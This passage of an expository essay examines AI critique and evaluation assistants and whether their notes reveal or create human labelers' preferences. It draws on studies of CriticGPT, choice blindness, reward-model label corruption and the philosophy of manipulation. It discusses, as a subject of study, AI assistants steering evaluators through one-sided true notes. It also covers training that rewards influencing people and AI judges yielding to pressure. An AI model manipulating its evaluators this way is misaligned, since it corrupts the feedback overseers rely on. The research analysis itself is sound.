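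The choice of inserted bugs also affected which errors CriticGPT reported. Before the researchers added a search step, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) raises a related problem with AI reviewers of research papers. The errors it used came from an AI system, and a manual audit found that 82.5% of them were genuine. But they may be the kind of error that AI systems find easily, in which case the results would overstate how well the reviewers find the errors that experts care about.

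### How long the list of flaws should be

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and also more likely to invent one. Their search step made this trade-off adjustable. For each piece of code it generated 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest value of:

reward model score + m × number of highlighted passages

Here m controls how much the search favors long critiques. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and highlights three passages, while another scores 1.4 and highlights six. With m = 0.1, the short critique wins by 2.3 to 2.0. With m = 0.3, the long one wins by 3.2 to 2.9. A setting the labeler doesn't know about could therefore change the list of flaws she sees.

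The researchers don't know which setting produces the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect data and train a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

Better critics can find more real flaws while inventing fewer. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers that is unrelated to the ratings dataset of the same name, compared several systems. The most thorough one found 64.4% of critical flaws in papers, compared with 31.1% for human reviewers. Only about 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented, compared with about 16.2% for another system. All of the invented flaws were minor, which is reassuring for an editor who only needs to know whether a paper has a fatal error. It is less reassuring for a reader choosing between two decent novels, because a few minor complaints could determine the choice.

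OpenAI later put a more capable code reviewer into everyday use and chose to make it less talkative. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want each comment to be worth more than it costs, which they express as:

P(correct) × savings − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

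Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 70% chance of being correct is worth 42 − 10 − 6 = 26 minutes. At a 20% chance, it is worth 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. In practice, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice for automated checks during training, preferring false alarms to missed bugs. An evaluation assistant in recursive reward modeling supports both human review and training. Its notes have to be selective enough for a person to check, but if they leave out a flaw that the person also misses, the next agent can learn to repeat it.

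False alarms do more damage when they follow a pattern, because random errors tend to cancel out. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make the trained model worse. For example, if a critic complains every time a short script lacks error handling, more comparisons will only make the reward model more confident that users want error handling. This could start with complaints like one in the paper's samples, where CriticGPT objected that code written to encrypt and decrypt a string didn't handle messages that weren't strings.

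A shared critique might also make people agree more. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper proves very little, but a critique that biased all four people in the same direction would produce the same pattern.

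### The answers that were once "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked a person to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second labeler gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

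The two percentages are for different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as likely to notice a serious problem. The 24% covers only answers where CriticGPT reported a problem. If CriticGPT is any good at finding problems, that set contains a higher share of bad answers, and a second labeler would have downgraded more of them even without reading a critique.

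An invented example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 "flawless" answers have a serious flaw, and CriticGPT reports a problem in 60 of those and in 140 of the sound ones. Suppose also that a second labeler notices 60% of serious flaws without help and 80% with a critique, and never downgrades a sound answer.

| | All 1,000 answers | The 200 with a reported problem |
|---|---|---|
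| Answers with a serious flaw | 100 | 60 |
| Downgraded without a critique | 60 (6%) | 36 (18%) |
| Downgraded with a critique | 80 (8%) | 48 (24%) |

This reproduces the published 6% and 24%, but the critiques account for only 6 points of the 18-point difference, and the choice of answers accounts for the other 12. If CriticGPT had reported problems at random, the critiques would account for all 18. Their actual contribution is probably somewhere in between, and it can't be narrowed down from the published figures. The reviewers also answered different questions, since one group had to say whether a particular problem was serious and the other rated the answer.

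The 24% figure shows that many "flawless" answers had problems that people acknowledged once somebody pointed them out, so a critic is a good way to decide which answers to recheck. The figure doesn't measure how much a critique changes a person's judgment of a given answer.

Having people review only selected items is common because it saves a lot of work. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset about AI judges, annotators reviewed only the records of agents' work in which a judge had flagged at least one error. The paper acknowledges that the dataset is therefore better for measuring how often the judges' flags are correct than how many errors the judges miss.

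### Randomizing the second look

A developer can isolate the effect of a critique by first collecting an unassisted verdict on every item. The critic then writes notes on every item, but nobody sees them yet. The developer randomly assigns each item to a second verdict with or without the notes, keeping the delay, screen and question the same for both groups. Random assignment should give the two groups about the same share of bad answers and close calls.

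If the developer only cares about items where the critic reports a problem, she can randomize within that set. For the "flawless" answers, she would have shown the critique for a random half of the flagged answers and hidden it for the rest.

Suppose there are 400 items in each group. Labelers change their verdict on 48 items (12%) without notes and on 120 items (30%) with them. The 12% reflects ordinary instability of the kind that retest agreement measures. The estimated effect of the notes is 30 − 12 = 18 points, and its standard error is:

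√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 400) ≈ 0.028

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the effect is probably between 12.5 and 23.5 points. With only 100 items in each group, the margin would be about 11 points.

The 18 points are a net figure, because notes can prevent changes as well as cause them. If the notes never prevented a change, they affected whether the judgment changed on 18% of items. If they prevented every change that would have happened without them and caused changes on a different 30% of items, they affected 42%. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases or identify which of the 120 changes the notes caused.

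The developer also has to decide whether the same people should judge both groups. A labeler who reads notes about missing evidence may start looking for it on items without notes too, which would make the notes seem less influential than they are. Assigning each labeler to only one group avoids this problem, but the results become less precise because one person's verdicts tend to be alike. For example, if 20 labelers in each group judge 20 items each, and the correlation between one labeler's results is 0.05, the margin of error grows from 5.5 to about 7.7 points. The wider margin is probably worth accepting if the notes teach people what to look for.

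Large experiments of this kind are feasible. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomized AI feedback on reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The AI commented on vague, mistaken or unprofessional remarks, and reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments. Reviewers edited 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. Without a control group, the study would have attributed to the AI some edits that reviewers make anyway.

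Even the 17-point difference is a slight overestimate. Of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback, 3,521 never received any, mostly because the AI judged them good enough. A fair comparison has to include them, since the control group contains good reviews too. If reviewers edited none of the 3,521, the edit rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%. If they edited them at the control group's rate of 9.4%, it would be 23.9%. Being selected therefore raised the rate by about 13 to 14.5 points. Thakkar and colleagues use the whole selected group when they estimate the effect on review length.

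The assisted and unassisted groups also have to do the work at the same time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind over several rounds. Between the first and last rounds, the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, apparently through practice. If the researchers had tested people alone in the first round and with help in the last, they could have wrongly attributed this gain of 7.6 percentage points to the assistant.

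One of their main results has a mild version of this problem. They let the AI rate the sentences it was confident about and had people rate the rest. The combined ratings were 89.3% accurate when people worked unassisted and 91.3% when they had assistance. But the assisted ratings came later, and some of the raters had already taken part in earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the gain.

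### Why a changed verdict isn't yet a better one

Suppose each of the 400 items in the assisted group has a correct answer, either "sound" or "flawed", and labelers got 320 of them right the first time. With notes, they change 120 verdicts. If 60 of the changes correct a mistake and 60 introduce one, they still get 320 right, so the notes have a large effect on the verdicts but none on accuracy. To detect an improvement, the developer needs items with known answers and has to count corrections and new mistakes separately.

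McAleese and colleagues tried this with programming-contest problems, where a set of tests shows whether a solution works. They gave labelers one working and one failing solution, with a critique of each, and 20 minutes to pick the one that worked. The critiques didn't help significantly. The researchers suspect this is because they had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique per solution. This explanation is reasonable, but the same imbalance could occur in training, where the agent makes a huge number of attempts and the critic may review each only once.

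Jain and colleagues also had reliable answers to compare against. People checked factual claims in sentences written by Google's Gemini models, either with one of nine versions of the assistant or with no help. On the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time. The version that provided search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%. None of the other versions helped significantly, partly because people followed the AI's wrong conclusions. With nine versions tested, one success at p = 0.023 could easily be luck, although it makes sense that evidence would help more than an unreliable opinion.

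In the final round, when the raters had more practice, even the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A developer who measures an assistant's effect once, with new labelers, shouldn't assume the effect will be the same a few months later.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so finding more flaws may not change the training signal. If critiques lower the ratings of two summaries from 5.6 to 4.9, the labeler could still prefer the same one.

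Saunders and colleagues first tried comparisons, using the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques written by humans made a single labeler significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be noise. The researchers then switched to finding flaws, because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure on that task. That was reasonable for a first experiment, but the 50% figure therefore comes from a task that favored the assistant. The comparison test was biased against the assistant, because revealing a flaw that all five people had missed would have made the labeler look less accurate.

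The developer could plant a continuity error in one of the two novels and check whether the notes help the reader find it. If they do, the reader has learned something true about the book. But she may also mark the book down more heavily than if she had found the error herself while reading, and this test can't show which penalty is right.

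## Testing whether assistance reveals a preference or creates one

The reader may always have hated continuity errors and missed this one, or she may have had no view on how much they matter until she read the notes. Psychologists and economists have argued about a general version of this question since the 1970s, mostly through experiments on gambles and shopping, and those experiments suggest ways to test an evaluation assistant.

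### Discovered and constructed preferences

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024) summarizes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* as the view that each person has coherent preferences, but her decisions don't always show them. Biases can affect her behavior in an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and experience she makes considered choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. If Plott is right, an assistant could speed up this discovery by pointing out things that the reader would otherwise learn to notice only after reading many novels.

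The rival view is that people often construct a preference when asked for it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that the evidence mostly favors this view, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

Much of that evidence comes from bets. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. A typical pair was:

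- **Safe bet:** an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- **Long shot:** a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The safe bet and the long shot are both worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

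Preference reversals can be expensive. Suppose a gambler prefers a safe bet to a long shot, but would buy or sell the safe bet for $2 and the long shot for $3. A trader could sell her the long shot for $3, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $2. She would end up a dollar poorer with no bet, and the trader could do it again as long as her preferences stayed the same.

In 1979 Plott and David Grether tried to make the reversals disappear. They tested thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, including weak incentives and the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This gives some support to Plott's hypothesis, but the penalties only gave people a reason to make their answers match, so the result doesn't show that the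 bet someone settled on was the one she had wanted all along. Sugden reports that when he and his colleagues tested the hypothesis, violations of standard decision theory often persisted after people had repeated the tasks for real money.

A question can change how much weight people give to each feature of an option. In one experiment that Slovic describes, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like movie passes and dinners instead of money. Apparently, asking for a price in dollars makes people focus on dollar payoffs. In another, 67% of people chose the more expensive of two road-safety programs, which saved more lives. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose the more expensive one. If the wording of a question can change how people weigh features, a note about a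 novel's pace probably can too.

### How an arbitrary preference can look stable

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than those with below-median numbers. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 on average, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

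Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people may begin with only a range of acceptable prices. In a process they call imprinting, an arbitrary influence can determine people's first answer within that range, and people then keep later answers consistent with it.

Lack of information doesn't fully explain the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an annoying 30-second noise and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents. They all knew what the noise was like, and hearing it more didn't remove the difference.

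Later studies found weaker anchoring effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020) found that a random number had no effect on people's valuations. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides's (2020) meta-analysis of 53 studies found a moderate overall effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. A developer shouldn't expect an irrelevant number to triple people's valuations. Imprinting is still a useful idea because it explains how someone could give consistent answers without starting with a settled preference.

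Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of prices, but the stable rankings offer only limited reassurance because ranking a good wine above a worse one is easy. The reader's choice between an absorbing slow novel and a lively shallow one is much closer to the choices that produce reversals.

### Views in between

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who helped found behavioral economics, took a middle position in emails to Sugden in 2015. He thought that choices depend on context, but that people also have preferences about the context in which they choose. Many would say, for example, that a choice made calmly, with time to reflect, better expresses their "true self".

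In one of his examples, which he had studied only informally, someone has lost either a theater ticket or its price in cash and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy, then changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first decided to buy and kept to that decision. The order affected people's first answers, but both groups tended towards the same final answer, as should happen when people discover a preference.

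With other problems, people who saw that they had chosen differently depending on whether a question described lives saved or lives lost couldn't say which choice was really theirs. Sugden, more skeptical than Kahneman, doubts that people have consistent views about which context brings out their true selves. But both agreed that people needn't have a preference for every choice, which seems a sensible starting point for evaluation too.

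A small calculation shows how a preference could be partly settled. Suppose the reader gives pace a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and immersion the remaining 1 − w. Novel a is 3 points better for immersion, and novel b is 4 points better for pace. She prefers novel a if:

3(1 − w) > 4w, which means w < 3/7, or about 0.43

If her weight on pace was already 0.3, she prefers novel a, and good notes should help her see that. If she has only a vague sense that the weight lies between 0.3 and 0.5, she could choose either novel, and notes that emphasize pace could push her towards novel b. But if the range is 0.1 to 0.3, she will pick novel a wherever in that range she ends up.

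Now suppose the reader learns from the notes that novel a contradicts its own plot, which cuts its lead on immersion from 3 points to 1. She would then prefer novel a only if w were below 0.2, so she prefers novel b if her w is anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. A new fact can therefore determine which novel she prefers without determining how much she cares about pace, and a single note can both reveal facts and create a preference.

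### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about what happens when a developer changes the notes.

| Test | If notes reveal a preference | If notes create a preference | What could mislead the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assistants emphasize different features | People reach mostly the same verdicts | Verdicts follow each assistant's emphasis | Assistants with the same bias will also produce agreement |
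| People see the same notes in different orders | They end with the same verdict | The order affects their final verdict | Some people stop reading early |
| People judge again later without the notes | The new verdict lasts | The new verdict may last or fade | People forget facts but remember their own answers |

To compare two assistants fairly, the developer should give both the same true facts and vary which ones each emphasizes. Otherwise, verdicts may differ because one assistant found a plot hole that the other missed. It also helps to choose opposite emphases, because two assistants trained on the same labelers' critiques could both overlook immersion, and their agreement would then show only that their training was similar.

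For example, suppose the developer randomly assigns 200 pairs of novels, half to notes that emphasize pace and half to notes that emphasize immersion. Readers choose the faster novel in 70 of the 100 pairs with pace notes and 40 of the 100 with immersion notes. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. It would be hard to argue that these notes only helped readers discover what they already wanted. If the figures were 58 and 55, the notes could have changed many verdicts while their emphasis had little effect on the result.

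Whether a change lasts is the least useful test. Under imprinting, an arbitrary first choice affects later ones, so the reader might keep choosing fast novels for months after the notes first led her to choose one. A change can also fade even if the notes revealed a preference she already had. She may return to novel a because she has forgotten the contradiction in chapter 30, though it would still bother her as much if someone reminded her.

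People also change their preferences while making a decision, as Simon et al. (2008) note in reviewing earlier research. Every test therefore needs an unassisted control group that spends the same time on each pair.

### Suggestions in a subjective labeling task

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports one of the larger experiments on how AI suggestions affect subjective judgments. The study recruited 410 people to identify themes in quotes from community conversations. The main set had 200 quotes about health and vaccine decisions in New York and 20 possible labels, such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labeled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

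Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. People didn't work faster, but they felt more confident and reported understanding the task better. The share who failed basic checks of understanding didn't change significantly, so people hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

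The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the human labels using F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and extra labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people working alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. The model's labels were the same in both cases, so the higher score came entirely from differences in the human labels. A developer who checks an assistant against assisted judgments could likewise mistake the assistant's influence on those judgments for an improvement in the assistant.

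A version with suggestions from Llama, another language model, comes close to testing whether different assistants lead to the same verdict. Llama scored 0.44 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, while the two models scored 0.62 against each other. These averages are compatible with each group following its own assistant, but also with both groups reaching the same labels. If the groups' labels were identical and each model independently matched 79% of them, the models would match each other about 0.79 × 0.79 = 62% of the time, as observed. Comparing the two groups' labels directly would be a better test.

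Some details better fit the view that assistance creates a preference. Without suggestions, all five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, this rose to between 28% and 38%, depending on the format, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. Highlighting a label gives people no new information about the quote, although some of the variation between formats could be chance.

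The effect also varied by label. GPT-4's score for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" was 0.81 with or without suggestions. For "Health Education & Support", it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have had a different idea of what that label covers, which people adopted when they saw its suggestions. This is plausible, but the suggestions may also have helped people find passages they had missed. In either case, a majority's approval doesn't show that the label still means what it meant to people working alone. A labeler who has to decide what counts as "helpful" faces a similar problem, although choosing a theme isn't the same as stating a preference.

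### Criteria that change during grading

People can also revise their standards without anyone telling them what to think of an output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a study of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for AI outputs. Nine practitioners each used the tool for up to 40 minutes. The supplied task was to extract up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched their grades.

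Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most entities.

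New criteria often seem to reveal preferences people already had. Someone who has never seen an AI system invent a company probably won't think to prohibit it, but would have objected if asked. Changing "all" to "most" is harder to explain this way, because the participants seem to have adapted their standard to what the model could do. They may have realized that the original rule was too strict, or just become used to the model's failures. A developer could test this by having one group grade outputs from a weak model and another grade outputs from a strong one, then asking both to grade the same new outputs. If the group that had seen the weak model was still more lenient, the standard would depend on which model people had seen.

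EvalGen also suggested its own criteria, and eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that these matched what they wanted. The tool may have put their existing wishes into words, but people would probably feel the same if a sensible suggestion had just created the wish.

One participant gave bad grades to some outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent grading can hide a change of mind. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would make criteria settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions. That seems right for open-ended tasks, but a study of nine people in one short session each can't show how long the changes continue or how common they are. The study is most useful as a warning that control groups grading without an assistant need to see as many outputs as those grading with one, since grading itself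 can change people's criteria.

### Defending a choice someone else made

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows why people's explanations of their verdicts can be unreliable evidence of where a preference came from. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed the response they had selected, but on four trials per person, the page secretly showed the one they had rejected.

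Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and 39 people didn't report any of their four. This is an example of choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice. One participant had picked a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

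The 91% figure measures how often people failed to report a swap. It isn't the rate at which their preferences changed, and no assistant was involved. The explanations suggest a more complicated picture:

| What the explanation was based on | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response shown after the swap | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response" | 35.5% |
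| The person noticed the swap | 9% |

People defended the substituted text in about one case in five, and more often gave reasons that fitted their original choice. AI raters did the initial sorting, and Wu acknowledges that having human raters check a sample would make the sorting more reliable. The page also showed only one response, whereas professional labeling tools often keep both visible, which should make a swap easier to notice.

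A labeler's explanation seems to be weak evidence that she had the preference before she received assistance. If the reader picks novel b after reading notes about pace and then writes an articulate paragraph about pace, she may be describing a taste she has long had or one she formed while reading the notes.

Wu also cites earlier experiments with further-reaching effects. Swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and secretly reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote. These results are another reason not to treat a preference's persistence as proof that it was discovered rather than created, since the experimenters knew it started from a choice or answer the person had not given.

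Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't solve this. Wu told fifteen language models that they had chosen a response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time. But in a separate test, when the experimenter said the rejected response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. A developer who uses such a judge to confirm that an assistant revealed the right verdict might only be testing how forcefully the assistant argued.

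### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then tested how much damage unnoticed errors could do during training by randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on the results, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

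The usual measure of quality barely changed. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 points, and with 30% reversed it fell by 4.5 points. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain this. If labelers prefer response a with probability p, and a share s of the labels is reversed, the reward model sees a preference for response a with probability:

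q = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

When p = 0.9 and s = 0.2, q is 0.74. The best-fitting gap between the scores falls by about half, from ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. Response a still has the higher score, so the accuracy test does not detect the change.

Reversing labels also changed the order of the responses, which is more harmful than narrowing the gap between them. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model preferred a different response from the uncorrupted model in about 11% of test pairs. Errors on close calls had the largest effect. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps changed the model's preferences in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps.

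Wu also had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The model trained with half the labels reversed made choices that were no better than random according to the uncorrupted model, yet the scores it gave those choices kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

The reversals were artificial, so the percentages don't predict what an evaluation assistant would do. An assistant's influence is more likely to follow a pattern, which could make the damage even harder to see. If notes consistently lead readers to give pace more weight, a reward model could learn the new standard and still show large gaps and high accuracy on other assisted verdicts. To detect the change, the developer would have to test the model on verdicts from people who hadn't seen the notes.

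### What trials of decision aids measure

Medicine has much more experience with tools meant to inform a choice without making it. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options, with their benefits and harms, for decisions such as cancer screening or knee surgery, and help patients think about what matters to them. The 2024 Cochrane review of these aids, by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, covers 209 studies with more than 100,000 participants.

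Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. In 21 studies that measured informed choices, patients who used an aid were about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. The reviewers had moderate confidence in that result. Whether patients make such choices is a better measure of success than how many change their minds, because an aid can also help a patient keep her original choice for better reasons.

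But the result doesn't settle whether the aids reveal preferences. A common measure counts a choice as successful only if the patient knows the main facts and chooses in line with her stated attitude. Suppose, as an invented example, that an aid raises the share of patients who know enough from 40% to 70%, while 70% choose in line with their stated attitude with or without it. If knowing enough and choosing in line with one's attitude are independent, the success rate rises from 28% to 49%, which is also 1.75 times as high. The aid would have taught patients a lot without bringing their choices any closer to their values.

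It also matters when patients state their values. If they do so after using the aid, their values and their choice could match because the aid influenced both. Slovic describes a similar worry that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised about informed consent. A doctor who explains the options may help construct the patient's preference, so the doctor's role isn't neutral even if the patient has the final say. MacLean thought this called for a more involved conversation, not for the doctor to withdraw.

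A developer can use the better version of this design. Before the reader sees any notes, she writes down what she wants from a novel and how she would trade one quality against another. Later, someone who doesn't know whether she had assistance judges which verdict better fits her description. She may leave out things she cares about, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the notes misled her. But if assisted readers know more about the novels and more often choose in line with what they wrote beforehand, that would be decent evidence that the notes helped them get what they already wanted.

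### Plot contradictions and matters of tone

The discovery hypothesis is strongest when an assistant points out a fact that the person can check and already has a reason to care about. If a character dies in chapter 12 but is alive in chapter 30, accurate assistants with very different priorities should all be able to show the writer the two passages. Once she has read both, the order of the assistant's notes shouldn't matter much. In OpenAI's summary experiment, people found more of the planted flaws when they had model-written critiques, so assistance can reveal facts of this kind.

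It is less certain how heavily she would penalize the contradiction. She might dislike it without having decided whether it outweighs a wonderful ending. An assistant could reveal the error and still create much of the penalty, for instance by putting the error at the top of a list headed "serious problems". A developer should therefore test whether her choice changes when the same error appears less prominently.

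An assistant is more likely to create a preference about tone. Suppose one assistant describes a narrator as dry and restrained, and another calls the same narrator cold. Neither has given the reader a new fact about the plot, and she may not have decided whether she likes this kind of voice. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely and colleagues) reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. If this applies to prose, reading a few sample pages might not prevent the assistant's description from shaping her preference.

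Some preferences about tone probably exist before an assistant mentions them. A reader who has abandoned a dozen novels with sarcastic narrators probably knows what she dislikes, and an assistant that warns her about another one helps her notice the sarcasm sooner. She could still have no preference about restraint. In code, the absence of error handling is a fact, but whether a user wants error handling in a ten-line script may depend on who brings it up.

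To get some idea of which preferences are settled, the developer can have people judge similar pairs several times without assistance, then randomly assign new pairs to notes with opposite emphases. If a reader rejects sarcastic narrators under both sets of notes, the developer can treat that as her preference with some confidence. If she likes restrained narrators when the notes call them dry but dislikes them when the notes call them cold, her labels reflect the notes more than her own preferences. The test doesn't settle whether training on those labels could still be acceptable.

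## Telling acceptable influence from distortion

If a reader likes restrained narrators only when they are described as dry in the assistant's notes, the notes have influenced her verdict. That isn't a fault in itself, since teachers and friends also shape people's taste in novels, and an assistant that never changed a verdict wouldn't be worth paying for. The developer needs a way to tell acceptable influence from distortion, which makes the reader's verdict a worse guide to what is in the book or to what she wants.

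The size of a persuasive effect is a poor guide to whether the influence is acceptable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were still more persuasive when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practiced for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

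The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could tie with it when it had to reply at human speed and length. People who give money after learning more about a charity haven't obviously been misled. There is also no correct donation to compare theirs with, so these experiments measure persuasion, not distortion. A large effect is a good reason to check an assistant's notes, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with them.

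### One-sided lists of true facts

Philosophers mostly discuss bad influence under the term "manipulation". A good test of their accounts is an assistant whose notes are all true but chosen one-sidedly. It tells the reader that nobody leaves the castle for nine chapters, but omits that eleven details from those chapters return at the end.

One common account, that manipulation bypasses a person's reason as subliminal advertising is supposed to do, seems too lenient here. The reader can check the note about the castle, think about it, and sensibly conclude that the book is slow, so on this account the assistant has done nothing wrong, even though it gave her a misleading sample. Someone could reply that the assistant did bypass her reason, because she can't reason about facts she never received. But by that standard almost every summary would be manipulative, since every summary leaves things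 out.

*Online Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2018) describes manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The reader can see the notes but not the rule for selecting them. If the developer adds the line "These notes list weaknesses only", the influence is no longer hidden, but the reader still doesn't know about the eleven details and may not guess that anything so important is missing.

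Exploitation is harder to judge. If the assistant's training rewarded notes that people agreed with, it may have learned to rely on their habit of treating a short list as complete. That looks like exploiting a weakness, but every useful summary also relies on the reader's lack of time. A reasonable test is whether she would reach the same verdict after seeing what the notes left out. If so, the summary saved her time, and otherwise it exploited her lack of time.

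The philosopher Robert Noggle has proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. This account fits the one-sided list best, because the castle chapters now matter more to the reader than they should. But how much they should matter depends on how much she cares about pace, which she may not have decided before reading the notes. The account also depends on what the manipulator is trying to do, but an assistant could have learned to be one-sided from labelers who happened to complain about pace. The motive matters less than the effect for evaluation, because a misled evaluator's verdict trains the reward model the same way whether or not anyone meant to mislead her.

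### How training can reward influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* how a system could come to influence people without anyone intending it. Most alignment methods, including the 2018 proposal, represent a person's preferences with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues ask what those methods reward if preferences can change.

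The usual model of an agent's task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of cognitive states to make a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. A cognitive state θ includes anything about the person that affects how she evaluates the agent's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition function becomes:

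T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

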